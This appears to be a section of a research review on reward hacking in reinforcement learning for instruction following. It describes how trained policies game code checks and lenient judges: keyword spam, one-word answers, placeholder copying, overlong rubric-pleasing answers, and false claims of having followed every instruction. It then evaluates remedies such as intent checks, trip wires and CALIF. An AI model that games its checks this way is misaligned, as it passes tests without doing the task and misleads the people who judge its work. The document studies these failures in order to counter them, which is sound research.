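A higher IFEval score can mean that a model follows instructions more carefully, or that it has been trained to count words and insert keywords. The three studies suggest that the second explanation is partly right, because the gain depends heavily on how closely the training instructions resemble IFEval's. VerInstruct's training instructions include many requirements for length, keywords and paragraph counts, and training on them raised Tülu 3 SFT's score by 16 points. RLCF uses instructions from real conversations, where such requirements are rarer, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's strict score by 0.1 points. That model had room to improve, since STAIF later raised its score by almost 18 points with data that contained many constraints.

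IFBench (Pyatkin) is a better test because its constraints are new. When Hong and colleagues compared STAIF with VerIF, the VerIF model scored 23.5 percent on IFBench and Tülu 3 SFT scored 22.1 percent. The training therefore removed about 2 percent of the model's failures on unfamiliar constraints, compared with half of its failures on IFEval. Hong and colleagues also found a smaller gain on CFBench than Peng and colleagues reported, four points instead of ten.

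The models trained by Weng and colleagues transferred their skills better than VerIF's did. Three of the four gained at least as many points on IFBench (Pyatkin) as on IFEval, although this is partly because they had less room to improve on IFEval. Training removed 14 to 38 percent of the starting model's failures on IFEval and 5 to 13 percent on IFBench (Pyatkin). By this measure, the effect on familiar types of requirement was two to three times as large as on new ones. It is unclear why VerIF transferred so much less, since Weng and colleagues used some of the same prompts. Their longer training, more varied prompts and different starting models could all have contributed.

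Weng and colleagues also removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks. They found 27, none of which overlapped with IFEval or IFBench (Pyatkin). After this filtering, a model could not memorize particular test prompts from the training set, but it could still practice the same kinds of requirement. For example, a training prompt with a 150-word limit would pass the filter even if a benchmark prompt on another subject had a 200-word limit.

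IFBench (Pyatkin) grades every response with code, so even a large gain on it would not be evidence of greater warmth or persuasiveness. FollowBench, CFBench and Arena-Hard test such qualities, but with language-model judges. The studies by Peng and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, which prevents a policy from gaining merely by suiting one judge. Using different judges offers less protection against biases that many judges share, such as favoring long or heavily formatted answers.

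Weng and colleagues showed three non-expert annotators 150 pairs of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after training, without revealing which was which. By majority vote, the annotators preferred the trained model in 50.7 percent of pairs and the original in 8.7 percent, and called the rest ties. Four language-model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3 percent and the original in 13.3 percent. The human comparison is only a partial check, because the prompts came from Arena-Hard v2.0 and two writing benchmarks. The annotators were therefore mostly comparing general quality, and probably rarely had to choose between a better-written response that broke a word limit and a worse one that met it.

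## How trained models exploit each checker

A policy exploits a checker when it earns more reward without improving its responses in the way the developers intended. A code check tests only one property of the text, so a response can pass it while barely addressing the request. A judge reads the whole response, but training can reinforce whatever makes that judge score responses too highly.

### Passing the checks without answering the request

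*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measures the first problem on IFBench (Pyatkin), where each prompt combines an ordinary request with one or two constraints. It reports constraint satisfaction, the percentage of responses that pass all their code checks under loose scoring, and response quality, a judge's 1-to-10 rating of how well each response answers the request with the constraints removed.

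The first test used existing frontier models and averaged the ratings of three judges. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. One prompt called for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That passes the check, but the judges gave it 2.00 for quality. Given the same request without the constraint, the model wrote a proper explanation and scored 9.33.

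The judge's rating can drop even when a model isn't neglecting the request. IFBench (Pyatkin) includes constraints such as writing every Nth word in French, and a judge that isn't shown the constraint will rate even a careful answer as odd.

Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of published models from Olmo 3, a family of open models, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In every pair, the later version satisfied more constraints but had lower response quality. The training also covered other tasks, so the code checks for instructions may not be the only cause.

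A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Each of the 95,373 training prompts had one to five checkable constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 percent, but response quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

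Responses often became very short. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's average length dropped from 485 tokens to 152. One prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullets. After training, the model listed the four names with the right marks but defined none of them. Another prompt asked for a Python function to be explained without using any word more than five times, and the response was "config".

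Meeting a difficult constraint may lower quality, and the loss was largest, at 2.05 points, on prompts where the trained model passed and the original had failed. But training also lowered quality by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model already met the constraints and the trained model still did.

### Adding a second signal to the code checks

Pyatkin and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in 2025. One of their prompts contained a mathematics problem about the price of flowers, plus requirements for length, keywords and highlighted text. The trained model kept repeating the required keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

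Their remedy uses a preference reward model to adjust the score V from the code checks:

- If V is above 0 and the reward model's score is above 7, the reward is V + 1.
- If V is above 0 and the reward model's score is 7 or less, the reward is V − 0.5.
- If V is 0, the reward stays at 0.

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. Keyword spam should fall below it and lose half a point. But the adjustment can also outweigh a failed check. If each check is worth one point, a cold cover letter that passes all three checks but scores below the threshold earns 2.5, while a warm letter that fails one check but scores above it earns 3.

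| Reward | IFEval | IFBench (Pyatkin) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code and preference reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept only 45 percent of the code-only gain on IFEval and 24 percent on IFBench (Pyatkin). The shortfall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because both benchmarks count an empty response as a success if it passes the checks. The mixed run's scores also come from step 1,100, while a typical run in the paper appears to have lasted about 2,000 steps.

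*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) started with a hybrid reward that required a response to pass every code check and satisfy a judge on every open-ended requirement. Policies still learned to exploit it, because the judge assessed each requirement in isolation and no checker tested whether the response did the task.

In one example, the prompt asks which basketball team is based in Plymouth and requires at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as [author]. A model trained without the remedy wrote a sentence full of bracketed words, including [team] and [city], and never named the team.

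The remedy is an intent check, in which a judge reads the request without its strict constraints and decides whether the response fulfils it. The response earns a reward only if it passes this check and all the others, so meeting the constraints can't compensate for ignoring the task.

To measure exploitation, Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wires", which are test instructions paired with known patterns of cheating. One instruction asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and a program flags any response that copies the placeholder. Other patterns include dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of these instructions for which the response matches at least one pattern. The trip wires never affect the reward, so training doesn't directly teach the policy to avoid them, but they can only detect tricks that the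 researchers anticipated.

With code checks alone, the hack rate peaked at 65.7 percent. Adding the judged requirements lowered it only slightly, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the hacking. The researchers report that the intent check reduced the rate from 14.5 to 7.6 percent, but they don't state which training configuration produced the 14.5 percent rate. For this check, a judge with 7 billion parameters worked almost as well as one with 32 billion, perhaps because it is easy to see that a response full of placeholders doesn't answer the question.

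Without the intent check, the trained model scored 90.0 percent on IFEval. The complete method, which includes the check, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.6 to 83.7 percent. If both results are for this model, as seems likely, the intent check lowered the score by about six points and left a gain of 11 over the original model. Some of those six points probably came from responses that passed without doing the task, as with the preference reward model.

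### Exploiting a lenient judge

Peng and colleagues noticed that the training reward in VerIF grew faster with a judge alone than with a judge and code checks, which they read as possible reward hacking. Faster growth is weak evidence by itself, because a lenient judge may also reward real improvements sooner. Even if hacking occurred, the policy trained with a judge alone still achieved most of VerIF's gain on IFEval.

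Mahmoud and colleagues tested for exploitation more directly by having stronger judges regrade the responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, with rubrics but no code checks. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. On responses generated before training, GPT-4o-mini made two to four times as many wrong approvals as GPT-OSS-120B.

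Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39 to 65% | rose from 63 to 75% |
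| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, so much of the later gain disappeared under stronger judges. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, shows the same pattern. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept almost all of its improvement. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate on medical questions still rose by about 25 percentage points under the weak judge.

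The researchers classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three kinds of error, each accounting for roughly a third. The judge gave credit when the response met only part of a compound criterion, inferred a statement that wasn't in the response, or matched the general topic instead of the specific claim. If the career break and the word "asset" appear in the same paragraph of the cover letter, a lenient judge might infer an explanation that isn't there.

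GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently triggered the same kinds of errors more often rather than discovering new ones. The exploitation rate may also have risen partly because real gains became scarce, since chance errors by the judge make up a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving.

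Developers may be able to detect when the panel's scores peak without using a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those responses were with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of that peak. Under the weak judge, the peak could not be detected from the training reward.

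### When the rubric is incomplete

A more accurate judge can't correct for criteria that are missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent.

On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses nearly tripled in length. The rubrics favored such responses because 90.2 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6 percent concerned errors or unwanted content. The analysis is correlational and each setting had only one training run, but the effects went in the same direction in all four runs. The loss of overall quality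 was at least roughly twice as large with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

RLCF's early models exploited a similar gap by writing overviews instead of responses. For example, an outline of a cover letter can mention the career break and score well on that checklist item. RLCF closes the gap by adding a universal requirement to every checklist, which works much like the intent check.

It is less strict, however, because RLCF averages its items. Suppose the three checkable requirements have a weight of 50 each, and the two open-ended ones and the universal requirement have a weight of 100 each. An outline that fails only the universal requirement would still earn 78 percent of the full score, while it would earn nothing under Guo and colleagues' rule.

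### Preserving quality without a judge

Yoon and colleagues argue that a second model is unnecessary. Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to measure how natural a response is as an answer to the request.

The reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

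The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest product of the other two terms. The first term, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which code can check. A code-only reward omits the second term, p(y | x), which is the probability of the response given the request alone.

CALIF estimates the missing term with the average log-probability per token:

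ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the text before it, and π is the frozen policy. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. "config" is an improbable answer to a request for an explanation, so its value is far below zero.

Rewarding high values directly doesn't work, because repetitive text is also highly predictable. CALIF therefore aims for a range. Before training, the frozen policy writes one response to the full instruction and another to the request without its constraints. CALIF scores both given the request alone, which yields a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If r is the share of code checks that a new response passes, its reward is:

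| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + 0.1 if r is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

If the bounds come out in reverse order, the response earns r up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

For the cover letter, the constraints are the word limit, the mentions of Rotterdam and the ban on bullets, and everything else is part of the request. Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −1.0, and three responses pass all the checks. A normal letter at −1.2 earns a reward of 1.1, the bare text "Rotterdam, Rotterdam" at −6 earns 1.0, and a letter that repeats one polite sentence at −0.4 earns 0.

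GRPO magnifies the difference between 1.1 and 1.0 when the whole group passes the checks. If two of four responses earn 1.1 and two earn 1.0, their advantages are +1 and −1. The bonus has much less effect when other responses fail. In a group with rewards of 1.1, 1.0, 0 and 0, the normal letter's advantage is +1.09 and the bare text's is +0.90, so training reinforces both. This dependence on the group may explain why CALIF preserved quality with a bonus of only 0.001.

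Results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show the purpose of each bound.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Code plus a direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
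| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 percent, a gain 43 percent as large as the code-only gain. Response quality was 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. Strengthening the usual drift penalty doesn't achieve the same balance. When the penalty was high enough to return Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00 percent.

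CALIF also performed well against rewards that gave the 0.1 bonus for a high score from a judge. It beat both judges tested, the policy itself and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 10 of 11 measures when training Tülu 3 and on seven when training Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. In both cases, training with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge produced higher response quality than training with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), which is unsurprising because the training judge used the same prompt as the evaluation. Qwen3-30B-A3B was also by far the most lenient of the candidate training judges Mahmoud and colleagues compared, so these results don't show that CALIF would outperform an accurate judge.

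CALIF removes the language-model judge from the reward, but its evaluation still uses such judges. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality in the training experiments, and the study reports no human ratings. On three broader benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the code-only reward, but those benchmarks also use language models to grade open-ended requirements.

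The likelihood is also a poor substitute for a judge when the starting policy needs to improve, because it measures whether a response resembles what that policy would normally write. If the policy normally writes cold cover letters, a cold letter falls within the range and earns the bonus. CALIF can therefore preserve a warm tone the policy already has, but it can't directly teach one.

### What a second checker catches

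A judge can catch keyword spam, copied placeholders and one-word answers if it evaluates the request as a whole. Code can catch several failures that judges reward. In the rubric experiments, the policy gained reward by writing longer answers, which a word limit would have penalized. Rubric-ARM's policy learned to end responses by claiming that they follow every instruction, but such a claim doesn't change how a program counts words. When a policy judges itself and starts approving everything, code can still reject a letter that is too long.

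Many hybrid rewards can still be exploited because they don't check each requirement twice. In VerIF, the judge doesn't recount the words, so if the word counter consistently miscounts words joined by unspaced dashes, the policy can learn to use more of them. RLCF scores some requirements with both checkers, but it averages the two scores, so a response still gets half credit when only one checker detects the fault.

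Both checkers can also miss a fault that no requirement covers. A policy could present the career break as an asset by claiming a nursing course that the applicant never took. The letter would pass all three code checks, and the judge might rate it more persuasive than an honest one. An intent check could approve it too, because it is still a cover letter for a nurse returning to work. A requirement against invented facts would help little, because the request includes almost nothing about the applicant, so the judge could not tell which courses are real.
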